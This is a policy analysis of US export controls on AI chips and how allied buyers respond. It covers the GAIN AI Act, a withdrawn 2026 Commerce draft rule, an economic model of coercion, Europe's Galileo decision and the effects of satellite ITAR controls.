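In September 2025, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Their text, published in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), says that Americans were waiting many months for advanced chips while chipmakers used scarce production capacity to supply embargoed countries and countries close to them.

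The act would have given American buyers a right of first refusal. Before selling advanced chips to a Chinese customer, Nvidia would have had to announce the offer, wait at least 15 business days and give preference to any American who wanted the chips. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, did not expect the sale to create one and was not offering the foreign buyer better terms. BIS would have had to reject any licence application without this certificate.

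The first version could have affected some partner states. It defined a "country of concern" as one that US intelligence believes hosts or intends to host a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. It also generally required licences for chip exports, though it exempted three of the EAR's favoured country groups. The version in the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), introduced that November, limited the first-refusal rule to buyers from embargoed countries, a few other heavily sanctioned ones, Macau and Hong Kong, so French buyers, for example, would not have had to wait behind American ones.

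The sponsors' argument about scarcity fits sales to allies better than sales to China. CSIS's *Export Controls*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, compares the H200, which Nvidia may sell to China under licence, with Vera Rubin, a newer product that American customers want. The two use different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory, so Nvidia cannot simply switch production from one to the other. Stopping an H200 sale to China would therefore do little for an American customer waiting for Vera Rubin. But allies buy the same models as Americans, so during a shortage their orders may well leave American customers waiting.

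The senators did not restrict sales to allies, which suggests that keeping chips from China mattered to them at least as much as shortening queues. If shorter queues had been their only goal, they would have had more reason to restrict sales to allies than sales to China. Banks said that the act "helps America beat China in the artificial intelligence race" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025).

The November version contained a clause about keeping computing power at home. It would have let "trusted" American companies send chips to any country except the countries of concern without certain licences, if they kept ownership and control of the chips. In return, a company would have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, meet security standards and undergo yearly checks. The location requirement resembled the Framework's 50% limit. The clause would have made building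 abroad easier for American cloud companies that accepted the limit, but would not have helped a Polish or Emirati operator.

The Senate passed the defence bill with the GAIN AI Act included on 9 October 2025, Mondaq reported. The House version did not include the act. Companies divided largely between buyers and sellers of chips. Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Amazon, like Microsoft a large buyer of Nvidia's chips, also supported it.

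The White House opposed the act too. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), White House AI adviser David Sacks urged Republican senators to drop it, and the administration feared it would undermine the strategy of spreading American technology around the world. In December lawmakers left it out of the final bill. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called that decision "wise" and said the act would have harmed the United States even more than the Diffusion Framework.

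A BIS rule soon included part of the idea. Since January 2026, companies applying to sell chips in the H200's class to China have had to certify that the United States has enough supply and that production for China will not take factory capacity from American users, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). This requirement is weaker than a right of first refusal because it gives American buyers no chance to claim the particular chips on offer.

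Banks also promoted a successor bill. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), it would require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress that exports do not undermine American supply before approving licences for less advanced chips. On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee cleared three other chip-related measures, or versions of them, for the next defence bill, including the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes all three as aimed at China's access to chips or its ability to make them. At a hearing that day, Huang said the highest-end chips should go to American companies, and Banks asked why, in that case, Nvidia had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act.

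### Asking foreign buyers to invest in the United States

The Commerce Department's draft rule of February 2026 would have applied directly to allied buyers. It had no exemption for close allies, whereas the Framework had exempted them from most of its restrictions. The department sent the draft to other agencies on 26 February under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation" and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason, according to *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026).

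What a buyer had to do depended on the size of the purchase, as Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* describes it:

- **Up to 1,000 chips:** For Nvidia's GB300 or similar chips, the exporter would get a faster approval.
- **Between 1,000 and 200,000:** The parties would need the department's permission before they could even apply for a licence. The buyer would have to disclose its business activities and allow American officials to inspect the site.
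- **200,000 or more for one organisation in one country:** The buyer's government would negotiate security assurances with Washington, and the buyer would have to invest in American AI infrastructure.

Freifeld, who reported on the draft for Reuters, says the largest purchases would have required either investment or security guarantees, whereas Tom's Hardware says they would have required both. Under Freifeld's account, an ally with good security could have met the terms without spending anything in the United States.

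The eight-chip server for Frankfurt would have qualified for the faster approval. A German operator that wanted 5,000 chips would have faced a new requirement for a licence and inspections. Few allied companies would have reached 200,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI among the companies affected. These companies already build data centres in the United States and might have met an investment condition with projects they were planning anyway.

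The department took the idea from its agreements in the Gulf, where buyers reportedly had to match each dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar in the United States. Under similar terms elsewhere, a buyer would own part of an American data centre and earn money from it, so Tom's Hardware overstates the burden when it concludes that such terms would double a buyer's costs. If a German company spends $10 billion at home and has to invest another $10 billion in Texas, where it earns 7% a year instead of the 9% it could earn elsewhere, the condition costs it $200 million a year. The harder part would be raising the second $10 billion, which is easier for a Gulf state's investment fund than for most European data-centre operators.

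Before the withdrawal, the department had promised its new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. People familiar with the draft told Reuters that it seemed burdensome too. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration over how to spread American AI while protecting national security.

### When conditions give leverage

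Conditions give Washington leverage if buyers would rather accept them than go without the chips. The Gulf agreements are the clearest success so far. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had needed licences for advanced chips since October 2023, so Washington could offer them something they lacked, and they had money to invest.

A promise to invest is weaker evidence of American leverage than a finished data centre. Gulf funds might have put some of the same money into American AI without being asked, so that leverage accounts only for the rest.

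Washington has less to offer Germany, which already buys accelerators without a licence. It would first have to restrict those sales and then offer to lift the restriction. A German buyer might accept the same terms as an Emirati one, but would be giving up the licence-free access it already had. The February 2026 draft could have shown how allies respond to such an offer, but it disappeared after 15 days.

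Reversals like this also weaken later offers. The Framework promised a higher cap to governments that gave security assurances. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), which shows the regulations as of July 2025, lists no country that had earned one. This is a poor test of the incentive, because BIS had stopped enforcing the rule in May, before companies had to comply. But a government that had hurried to give assurances would have gained nothing from them, so the next government offered such a deal has a reason to wait.

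Threats are harder to assess. The November 2026 rule warns that Commerce could impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or put companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said at about the same time that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia may have acted to avoid American measures, though it also has its own reasons to track data centres' power use. If it hoped to avoid the new licence requirement, it did not succeed.

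The American AI Exports Program requires sellers to exclude Chinese technology and Chinese companies from their packages, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026). The 78 applications show that companies will accept this condition in return for government support, but not that foreign buyers will accept it.

China is the best-documented case of a buyer turning away from American chips. After BIS eased its licence reviews for H200 sales in January 2026, Chinese customs officials told agents that the chips could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies to halt orders. It later let a few companies import some while steering others toward Chinese chips. Eastland reports that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences by November.

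China refused the chips after Washington had loosened the controls, so the new terms alone cannot explain the refusal. Howell argues that years of American restrictions had pushed China to speed up its efforts to make its own chips. An ally is unlikely to refuse in the same way soon, because it does not see the United States as a military rival and usually has no domestic chipmaker comparable to Huawei. Still, the case shows that a buyer may pay more, or accept worse chips, to avoid depending on a supplier it does not trust.

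The type of condition also matters. A German bank that rents computing power probably wants the data centre to be secure anyway, so a security standard costs the operator little extra. Inspections by American officials are more sensitive, particularly if the data centre handles government records. An investment requirement uses capital the buyer may have wanted to spend at home. If Washington asks for all three, it may have to give up some security to get the investment.

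*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the leverage may not last because developers can increasingly improve AI through better algorithms and model design, which makes the newest chips less decisive. It adds that Washington's policy changes give friendly governments a reason to spread their digital infrastructure among several like-minded countries. A buyer that cannot replace Nvidia this year may accept almost any terms for its next order while starting to pay for an alternative.

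## The allies' case for depending less on the United States

Many officials and scholars in allied countries think that looser American rules don't solve their main problem, which is that Washington can tighten the rules again. An operator in Frankfurt, for example, can buy accelerators without a licence only as long as Washington keeps the present rule. They therefore think allies should use their current access while preparing to lose it.

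Al Bayan's *قيود التصدير الأمريكية تشعل سباق السيادة التكنولوجية بأوروبا* (2026) reports that Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, told a conference in Paris on 4 December 2026 that Europe must ask who controls AI models, computing infrastructure and other vital inputs. He cited the June 2026 directive, after which Anthropic suspended two of its most advanced models, as proof of the risk. UA.News' *Virkkunen urges cooperation on AI chips only with highly trusted partners* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, has acknowledged that Europe depends heavily on AI chips from a few American companies, but she also called the United States traditionally the EU's closest partner on security and technology.

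In *Sovereign by necessity?*, the British scholars Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write that a state that produces the most capable AI models can withdraw access to them in days, faster than any buyer can find a replacement. It can also restore access selectively and ask for limits on cooperation with China in return. They worry most about cyber defence, because attackers may keep tools that defenders in an allied country have lost. They expect such coercion to make allies look for other suppliers, and repeated coercion to make them do so faster.

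### How dependence gives a supplier power

Three economists, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, work out this argument formally. In their model, one dominant country, the "hegemon", controls an input that companies elsewhere need. Their main example is American financial services. The model has three stages:

1. Every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own companies, and cannot change them later.
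2. The hegemon demands payments, changes in what foreign companies buy, or political concessions. It threatens to cut off any company that refuses.
3. Each company accepts or refuses, and then produces with the inputs it still has.

A company accepts if:

V − T ≥ V°

V is what the company earns with the hegemon's input, after making any changes the hegemon demands. V° is what the company would earn without the input, and T is the payment. The hegemon can therefore demand concessions worth up to the difference between V and V°.

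Suppose a European company earns €100 million a year with American chips and would earn €60 million without them. Washington can demand concessions worth up to €40 million. If it demands the full amount, the company keeps €60 million, the same as it would earn without the chips. The company's government can help only by raising what the company would earn without American chips. If the government supports a European chipmaker and steers all the company's orders there, the company might earn €75 million, which is €15 million more than it kept under American demands, and Washington would receive no concessions.

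Both sides lose in this outcome, because American chips would have produced €100 million. Washington could avoid the loss by promising in advance to take no more than €10 million. The company would then keep €90 million, its government would have no reason to build an alternative, and Washington would get €10 million instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues use this reasoning to show that a dominant supplier can gain by limiting its own power.

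In the simplest version of the model, governments without such a promise stop using the hegemon's input altogether. The economists call this result stark, and in their general version governments only tend to move away from the hegemon. They also find that policies to reduce dependence can go too far. Each country that leaves a shared system makes it less useful to the others and gives them more reason to leave.

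The case for government action depends on economies of scale or on effects on prices. Where neither exists, a government cannot improve its companies' position without the hegemon, and its best policy is to do nothing. Chipmaking has large economies of scale, so the argument can apply there. But the model assumes that the hegemon keeps its promise. In the example, Washington could break the promise once the company has stayed with American chips, and take another €30 million.

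### What losing a supplier costs

The cost of losing a supplier rises faster than the supplier's market share. Clayton and colleagues use a standard formula for the price of a group of imported inputs:

P = (Σ aᵢ pᵢ^(1−s))^(1/(1−s))

Here pᵢ is each supplier's price and aᵢ is a weight for how much the buyer values that supplier's version. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily the buyer can replace one version with another. Each supplier's part of the sum is proportional to its share of spending. If a supplier with share w disappears, 1 − w of the sum remains, and the price of the group rises by a factor of:

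(1 − w)^(−1/(s−1))

This factor applies to imported inputs as a group. The buyer's total costs rise by less if it can also use domestic inputs. The table shows both cases for s = 3. The last column assumes that the buyer spent half its money on domestic versions. It also follows the economists in setting the elasticity between domestic and imported versions at half of s, or 1.5.

| Share of imports the hegemon controls | Price of imported inputs after a cut-off | Price of imported and home-made inputs together |
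|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.41 times | 1.18 times |
| 80% | 2.24 times | 1.44 times |
| 90% | 3.16 times | 1.64 times |

If the buyer reduces the hegemon's share from 90% to 80%, the factor in the middle column falls by 0.93, compared with only 0.12 for a reduction from 50% to 40%. A small second supplier therefore helps most when one country controls nearly all of the supply.

In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, an article for a general audience, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) think the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect on Russia partly because it had developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after invading Crimea in 2014. They advise countries to find the few inputs for which they have almost no alternative and diversify their sources of those, instead of cutting trade in general.

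The loss depends heavily on s. The economists use 1.78 for financial services and 6 for goods. With a 90% share, the price of imports would rise by a factor of about 19 with the first figure and 1.6 with the second. Neither value of s is an estimate for AI chips, so the formula shows why high shares matter but cannot be used to calculate how much a chip cut-off would cost Germany.

For accelerators, w is the share that Washington can cut off. Under the foreign direct product rule, that share includes nearly all European designs as well as American ones. A German operator that bought European chips would have a second supplier but almost the same exposure to Washington. Chinese chips made without American equipment would lower that exposure, but they would make the buyer dependent on China, which most allies want even less. The small, cheap diversification that works for payments is therefore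 hard to achieve in chips.

### Why Europe built Galileo when GPS was free

The Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite navigation system, was free to use when Europe decided to build its own system, Galileo. Free access did not satisfy the European Commission's *Galileo* (1999), which proposed the new system for several reasons:

- **Control:** Europe would have no control over systems on which the safety of its transport depended.
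- **Price:** The United States might start charging, and Europe could not build an alternative quickly.
- **Industry:** European companies might miss much of a world market that could reach €40 billion by 2005. Building the system would support 20,000 jobs and running it would create 2,000 permanent ones.
- **Quality:** GPS worked poorly in cities and in the far north, and could not guarantee the reliability that transport needed.

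The Commission expected Galileo to cost between €2.2 billion and €2.9 billion. Before proposing it, the Commission had asked the United States about running a system jointly. American negotiators refused to share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons. If Europe accepted GPS as the global standard, they would consider stating an intent to keep the signal free, giving a period of notice before any planned withdrawal, and ending "selective availability", the deliberate degrading of the civilian signal.

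Neil Kinnock, the transport commissioner, had asked for much more: a full European role in developing and operating the system, guarantees of adequate control over the signals, and equal terms for European industry, according to CORDIS's *Commission outlines strategy for European role in GNSS development*. Japan, by contrast, issued a joint statement with the United States recognising GPS as a global standard. It later built its own regional system to work alongside GPS.

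Accounts differ on how much the fear of losing GPS mattered in Europe's decision to build Galileo. SpaceNews describes the possibility that the United States might arbitrarily shut off GPS as a driving political motive from the mid-1990s. The European Space Agency, which developed Galileo with the European Commission, names independence as the chief reason in *Why Europe needs Galileo*.

Gleason's dissertation, *Galileo* (2009), uses official documents and interviews to compare the motives behind four decisions. Gleason concludes that civil and economic aims mattered most when governments approved Galileo's first phase in 1999. Transport officials led the project, while European armed forces showed little interest and contributed no significant money.

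The commercial case then weakened, partly because GPS was free. German and British transport ministers held up the next phase for more than a year because they doubted that private investors would pay. Heads of government and senior military officers pressed them to approve it, and they did in March 2002. By then a letter from Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, had worsened relations with European governments. In 2007 the planned partnership with private companies collapsed, and the EU decided to pay for the whole deployment with public money. Gleason finds that security and power mattered most in both 2002 and 2007, though European pride and the EU's credibility also counted in 2007.

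Gleason's finding for 1999 gives little weight to official words such as "independence" and "strategic" unless military money or planning accompanied them, and Gleason acknowledges that counting them could change the result. But a buyer worried about losing access wants independence above all, even if a civilian ministry pays for it. Fear of losing access was therefore probably an important motive for Galileo from the start, and it helped sustain the project when the commercial case failed. It was probably not enough on its own to launch the project, because Germany and Britain cared more about commercial returns.

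Europe continued with Galileo after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, so that grievance was not its only motive. In 2004, the EU agreed to move Galileo's restricted government signal to a frequency where American forces could jam it without disrupting their own military signal. Governments that mainly wanted to escape American military power would probably not have accepted this. They wanted to run their own system while staying on good terms with an ally.

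Galileo fits the model's prediction that buyers pay for an alternative before anyone cuts them off. It is weaker evidence that a better promise of access would have stopped Europe from building Galileo, because Europe also wanted the jobs and the market. The 2004 agreement made Galileo and GPS compatible, so that one receiver could use both, and Galileo did not replace GPS. An ally can reduce its dependence this way while the American product remains in wide use.

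### What would make a promise credible

Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the United States could calm the worries that the June shut-off increased. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops. But they conclude from Galileo that such "assurances are never fully credible", even between friends. A promise is more believable if breaking it would take the United States a long time or harm its own interests.

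A treaty would be the most formal commitment the United States could make. It needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and breaking it would make other governments doubt other American treaties. But a president can leave a treaty without the Senate's consent, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Trade and technology agreements also commonly allow exceptions for national security, which Washington would probably cite if it stopped exports. The recent chip agreements with Gulf states did not go through the Senate, which made them quicker to reach but also easier for a later president to drop.

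Congress could instead pass a law barring BIS from requiring licences for named allies, or requiring it to give six months' notice first. Officials could not then reverse the policy with a letter to one company. But a later Congress could repeal the law, and a president might use emergency economic powers to get around it unless the law ruled that out. Allied buyers would also need a new right to sue, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary court review.

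Owning chips gives a buyer protection that does not depend on American promises. If a German company has accelerators in Frankfurt, Washington cannot take them back by changing a rule, and they will keep running if exports stop. But the owner still needs spare parts and software updates, and the chips fall behind newer ones. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a new chip three years later would be about four times as fast. Chips in Germany also give less protection if an American cloud company owns them, because Washington can give orders to that company.

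An ally that owns chips can still lose access to a closed model that runs in Virginia. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend storing the weights of an open model locally, with enough chips to run it, and regularly practising the switch to it. Running such a model can take a sizeable installation. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, recommends using at least 64 accelerators, which would fill eight of the servers in the Frankfurt example.

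Allies could also discourage the United States from breaking a promise by threatening to withhold something in return. The model leaves this out because only the hegemon can make threats in it. Allies could threaten to withhold the lithography machines that print advanced chips, for example, since the Dutch company ASML leads the world in making them. Carrying out that threat would be awkward, though, because TSMC uses ASML's machines to make the accelerators that Europe buys.

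Washington has its own reason to avoid a firm commitment. If a company in an allied country began passing chips to China, a six-month notice period would give the company time to move the chips. A workable promise would need an exception for such cases, but a broad exception would make the promise less reassuring to allies.

### What independence would cost

Critics reply that full independence would do allies more harm than good, and some European defence officials agree. They put European cloud and AI technology eight to ten years behind American systems and warn that replacing those systems too quickly would create new weaknesses, according to IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026). One official said of relying on American technology, "We would be less secure if we didn't." Some companies are moving gradually. Airbus, for example, is shifting some important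 applications from Amazon's cloud to the French provider Scaleway.

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September 2026 that Europe does not need to develop the most advanced AI to benefit from it, according to mitk.am's *Եվրոպայի առաջնորդները հրաժարվում են առաջատար արհեստական բանականության մրցավազքից* (2026). The French developer Mistral called this approach a strategic mistake because much of the value stays with whoever creates the technology. Mistral would gain from public support for European models, but its objection also reflects a real disadvantage of depending on others, since a buyer's payments finance its supplier's next model.

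AI computing capacity would cost Europe far more than Galileo. In a report for von der Leyen, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, puts Europe's current capacity at one to two gigawatts and recommends 36 by 2030, according to Al Bayan. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a cost of nearly $40 billion for a one-gigawatt AI data centre. At that price, the extra capacity would cost about $1.4 trillion. Much of the money would buy American-designed chips, so Europe could still depend on Washington for replacements.

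President Emmanuel Macron brought together the heads of companies including Mistral, ASML and BMW in Paris to reduce Europe's dependence on the United States and China. Their plans include chip development centres, but UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* reports that they have not yet set budgets or dates.

Woodward and Rogoyski accept that almost no country outside the United States and China can realistically train models that keep up with the best. They recommend national or regional data centres that can run open or licensed models for government and essential services. They estimate the cost at tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, though such a system would still trail the best American models.

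A rough calculation supports a limited fallback. Suppose losing American AI would cost a country €50 billion, and there is a 10% chance of this happening in the next ten years. The expected loss is €5 billion, so a €100 billion programme would not pay for itself as protection. A €200 million fallback that prevented a tenth of the damage would reduce the expected loss by €500 million. A cautious government might pay more than these averages suggest, because it could not easily absorb the full loss. The calculation also leaves out bargaining power. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a country with a usable fallback can refuse more of Washington's demands, even if Washington never cuts it off.

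## Whether satellite export controls created foreign competitors

Supporters of easier chip exports often cite commercial satellites. In 1999 the United States put satellites under ITAR, its rules for arms exports. American manufacturers then lost market share, and a French company advertised a satellite with no parts that ITAR covered. American companies probably did lose some sales because of the controls. But Europe already had strong satellite makers in 1999, and critics of the controls usually quote figures that exaggerate the damage.

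### From munitions to commercial goods and back

The State Department treated satellites as munitions for most of the Cold War. In 1988 President Reagan agreed to let China launch nine American commercial satellites over six years, according to Mahon's *The International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2008). After the Chinese government suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, Congress banned such launches unless the president granted a waiver each time.

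President George H. W. Bush moved the less advanced communications satellites to the Commerce Department's list in 1992, and President Clinton moved the rest in 1996. The State Department kept control of the technology for making them. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) explains that a company with a Commerce licence for a satellite could exchange information about it with foreigners without applying again.

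This arrangement ended because two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed, one in 1995 and one in 1996. After the second failure, an insurance broker wouldn't insure more launches until the Chinese launch company explained what had happened. The company set up a review committee that included engineers from the American satellite makers Loral and Hughes, but no American officials. The committee questioned the Chinese account and named two other possible causes. The Defense Department concluded that this had very likely helped China find the real fault, and critics feared that the same knowledge would improve Chinese missiles. Three American companies later agreed to pay $65 million in fines.

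While a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox was still investigating, Congress voted to put all commercial satellites back on the Munitions List, effective 15 March 1999. The alleged violations mainly concerned help with a Chinese rocket, and the Commerce Department's satellite licences had never covered such help. But the new law applied to every foreign customer, so an American company needed the State Department's approval even to sell a satellite to Canada.

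A January 2013 law allowed the president to move satellites back to the Commerce list. That May, the U.S. Department of State (2013) proposed a more precise list of the space items it would still control. Most commercial satellites and their parts returned to the Commerce list in November 2014, and many then qualified for the Strategic Trade Authorization exception for close allies.

The 2013 law kept the embargo on China by requiring officials to refuse applications for China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. Kevin Wolf, a senior Commerce official, said in 2016 that no American part, however minor, could go to China inside a foreign satellite. The United States had loosened the rules for its allies but not for its main rival, and many people now want the same approach for AI chips.

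### What companies told the government

The best evidence on lost sales comes from two government surveys. For the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the Commerce Department sent a mandatory questionnaire to 274 space companies and business units, and 202 responded. They estimated that ITAR licensing had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or about $588 million a year. That was about 1% of the industry's total revenue, but Hoffner estimates that it was 17% of the industry's foreign sales.

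Companies lost most of these sales because of delays, since officials refused only about 1% of ITAR applications. A company needed a technical assistance agreement from the State Department before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, and the average wait for one rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006. According to the Space Foundation's *ITAR and the U.S. Space Industry*, some foreign governments took advantage of the delays by setting bid deadlines they knew American companies could not meet, which protected their own manufacturers without an open trade dispute.

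The rules were hardest on small suppliers. Complying with export controls cost the largest contractors about 1% of their foreign sales and makers of simple components and materials nearly 8%.

The industry kept investing despite the lost sales. From 2003 to 2006, its research spending grew by about 8% a year and its workforce grew by 22% in total. This counts against the argument that companies need foreign sales to pay for research. However, the US government paid for about half of the research, and exports brought in about a tenth of revenue or less, so the industry could absorb losses that might hurt a company with mostly commercial customers.

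The second survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), was much larger, collecting answers from 3,780 organisations between June 2012 and April 2013. Of these, 995 had exported space products or services under American controls, and 35% of those exporters reported losing sales. Their estimated losses for 2009 to 2012 totalled between $988 million and $2 billion, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. Two organisations thought they had lost more than $100 million each, but most of the losses were small, with 226 organisations putting theirs below $2 million.

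The survey also asked about other effects. The percentages below, which Hoffner reproduces, are shares of the 995 exporters.

| Reported effect of the controls | Share of exporters |
|---|---|
| The organisation avoided exporting ITAR products | 25.7% |
| Foreign organisations designed out American products or avoided buying them | 22.5% |
| Foreign organisations offered "ITAR-free" products | 19.7% |
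| The organisation changed its research spending | 10.1% |
| The organisation abandoned or changed a line of business | 8.3% |
| The organisation moved production or research abroad | 1.9% |

Most of the 19 organisations in the last row had set up a separate site abroad to handle foreign business. One company, for example, had a full production line in France. Such sites move some work out of the United States, but that is different from closing an American factory. The survey is therefore much stronger evidence that foreign buyers turned to other suppliers than that American production moved abroad.

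Both surveys rely on what American companies believed about their customers, and neither asked the foreign buyers. A company that loses a contract to a European rival may blame the rules when its price was too high. The 2014 questionnaire also gave companies a list of eight harmful effects to choose from but no list of benefits. The 2007 estimate, however, leaves out wider market opportunities that companies never pursued. The true loss could therefore be higher or lower than the companies thought.

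The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated that American companies lost $21 billion and 9,000 jobs to trade restrictions between 1999 and 2009, according to Forecast International's *Changing U.S. Export Laws Affect Satellite Production Going Forward*. That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the estimate from the 2007 survey. Forecast International cautions that other factors could have contributed to the losses, because many European manufacturers could by then match American ones on price and technology.

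### Why the figures for market share differ

Critics of the controls usually cite the fall in the American share of the satellite market, but they do not all measure the same market. The Air Force Research Laboratory alone gives three versions:

| What the share measures | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites, government ones included | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) |
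| Number of commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 65% (2002–2006) |
| The same, for geostationary satellites only | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% (2002–2006) |

Geostationary satellites stay above one point on the equator, and most are large and expensive. In the late 1990s, American companies launched dozens of smaller satellites into low orbits for the Iridium and Globalstar telephone networks. Counting each of these the same as a geostationary satellite raises the American share before 1999 and makes the later fall look steeper. Without them, the American share falls by only ten percentage points.

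A widely quoted fall from 83% to 50% comes from The Space Review's 2006 essay *The effects of export control on the space industry*, and *The Economist* later repeated the numbers. They cover commercial satellites only, and the starting figure is close to the 84% in the table, which includes the telephone networks. The essay says that export rules are not entirely to blame.

Some critics have quoted an even larger fall, from about 75% to 25%. None of the multi-year averages in the table is close to 25%. Comparing single years could produce such a drop, because the market for large satellites is small. If customers worldwide order 20 in a year, each order accounts for five percentage points of the market, so a few contracts can change a country's share sharply from one year to the next.

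### The "ITAR-free" satellite

Milbank's *ITAR reform a work in progress* notes that ITAR still applies to American parts after they are built into foreign products. A French manufacturer that used such parts needed the US government's permission to launch the finished satellite from China, and the government would not give it. So in 2002 France's Alcatel Space began to market satellites without ITAR parts, based on its Spacebus 4000 model. Thales bought the business a few years later and kept selling them as Thales Alenia Space.

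The main attraction was access to China, which offered cheap launches and had its own satellite operators. SpaceNews reported that the company had sold about half a dozen ITAR-free satellites in six years for launch on Chinese rockets. Buyers included APT Satellite of Hong Kong and the government of Turkmenistan.

In 2008 the State Department began to question whether the satellites were free of controlled parts. Thales accounted for everything it had received under ITAR licences but refused to hand over a full list of components, saying that this would break French law and its contracts with customers. For years the company had accused the State Department of adding ordinary components to the Munitions List to block sales to China.

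In August 2013 Thales, which had by then given up the ITAR-free line, gave a different explanation. It said American suppliers had been wrongly labelling ITAR parts as commercial since about 2000, SpaceNews reported. One of them, Aeroflex of New York, accepted an $8 million fine, half of it suspended. Aeroflex had shipped 100 custom-made circuits to France between 2001 and 2003 for Spacebus 4000 satellites that later flew on Chinese rockets, according to SpaceNews.

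The most famous example of design-out had therefore relied on controlled American parts all along. Alcatel and Thales had a strong commercial reason to remove these parts but failed, which suggests that Europe could not easily replace them. American companies still lost business, because customers chose these satellites believing that American rules did not apply.

The Space Review calls Alcatel the greatest beneficiary of American export policy and says its market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004. If those figures measure revenue, ITAR-free satellites can explain little of the growth, because manufacturers book revenue in the year of launch and the first ITAR-free satellite did not reach orbit until April 2005.

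Designing out American parts may have worked better for single components. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the makers of a European star tracker, a device that works out which way a spacecraft is pointing, replaced its American parts with French ones. Several European governments also paid for a small communications satellite that would come in versions with and without ITAR parts. The Space Foundation reports that the ITAR-free version was expected to cost more, so its backers must have thought some customers would pay extra to avoid American rules.

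### Hoffner's case against the usual story

Hoffner, in a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the ITAR-free satellite did little to push the United States out of the market. The argument has five parts:

- **The recovery:** Most studies stop at about 2008. The American share was already returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, more than before 1999, while ITAR still applied.
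- **The starting point:** Revenue appears in the year of the launch, at least three years after many satellites are ordered. Much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998 therefore came from satellites that customers had ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied.
- **The telecoms crash:** The steepest fall came in the early 2000s, when the dot-com bubble burst. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and another company, Teledesic, cancelled a large network.
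- **The end of the product:** Almost nobody was selling ITAR-free satellites by the time the rules changed in 2014.
- **Other motives:** Europe and China wanted space industries for their security, jobs and technology, and would have built them anyway.

The timing supports Hoffner. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's study, the American share of revenue fell from about 63% in 1999 to about 40% in 2001. The Space Review estimates that revenue arrives 20 to 30 months after a contract, so many of the satellites launched in 2001 were ordered before the new rules took effect. Later orders under ITAR may have kept the share low, but they cannot explain all of the early drop.

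The telecoms crash probably explains only part of the American loss of market share. World revenue from making satellites averaged $10.4 billion a year in 1996–1998 and $10.2 billion in 2002–2006, so the market had hardly shrunk. American revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion a year, while revenue in all other countries rose from $3.9 billion to $5.9 billion. A crash reduces one country's share only if it hits that country's companies harder than others. This one probably did hit American companies harder, because they had built most of the satellites for the telephone networks, but foreign manufacturers also gained a lot of new business.

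The fall in the American share of revenue from 63% to 41% and its recovery to 69% are both poor measures of competition for foreign customers. The figures come from the Satellite Industry Association, whose revenue series includes government satellites, so an expensive American military satellite raises the American share even if no foreign customer has bought anything.

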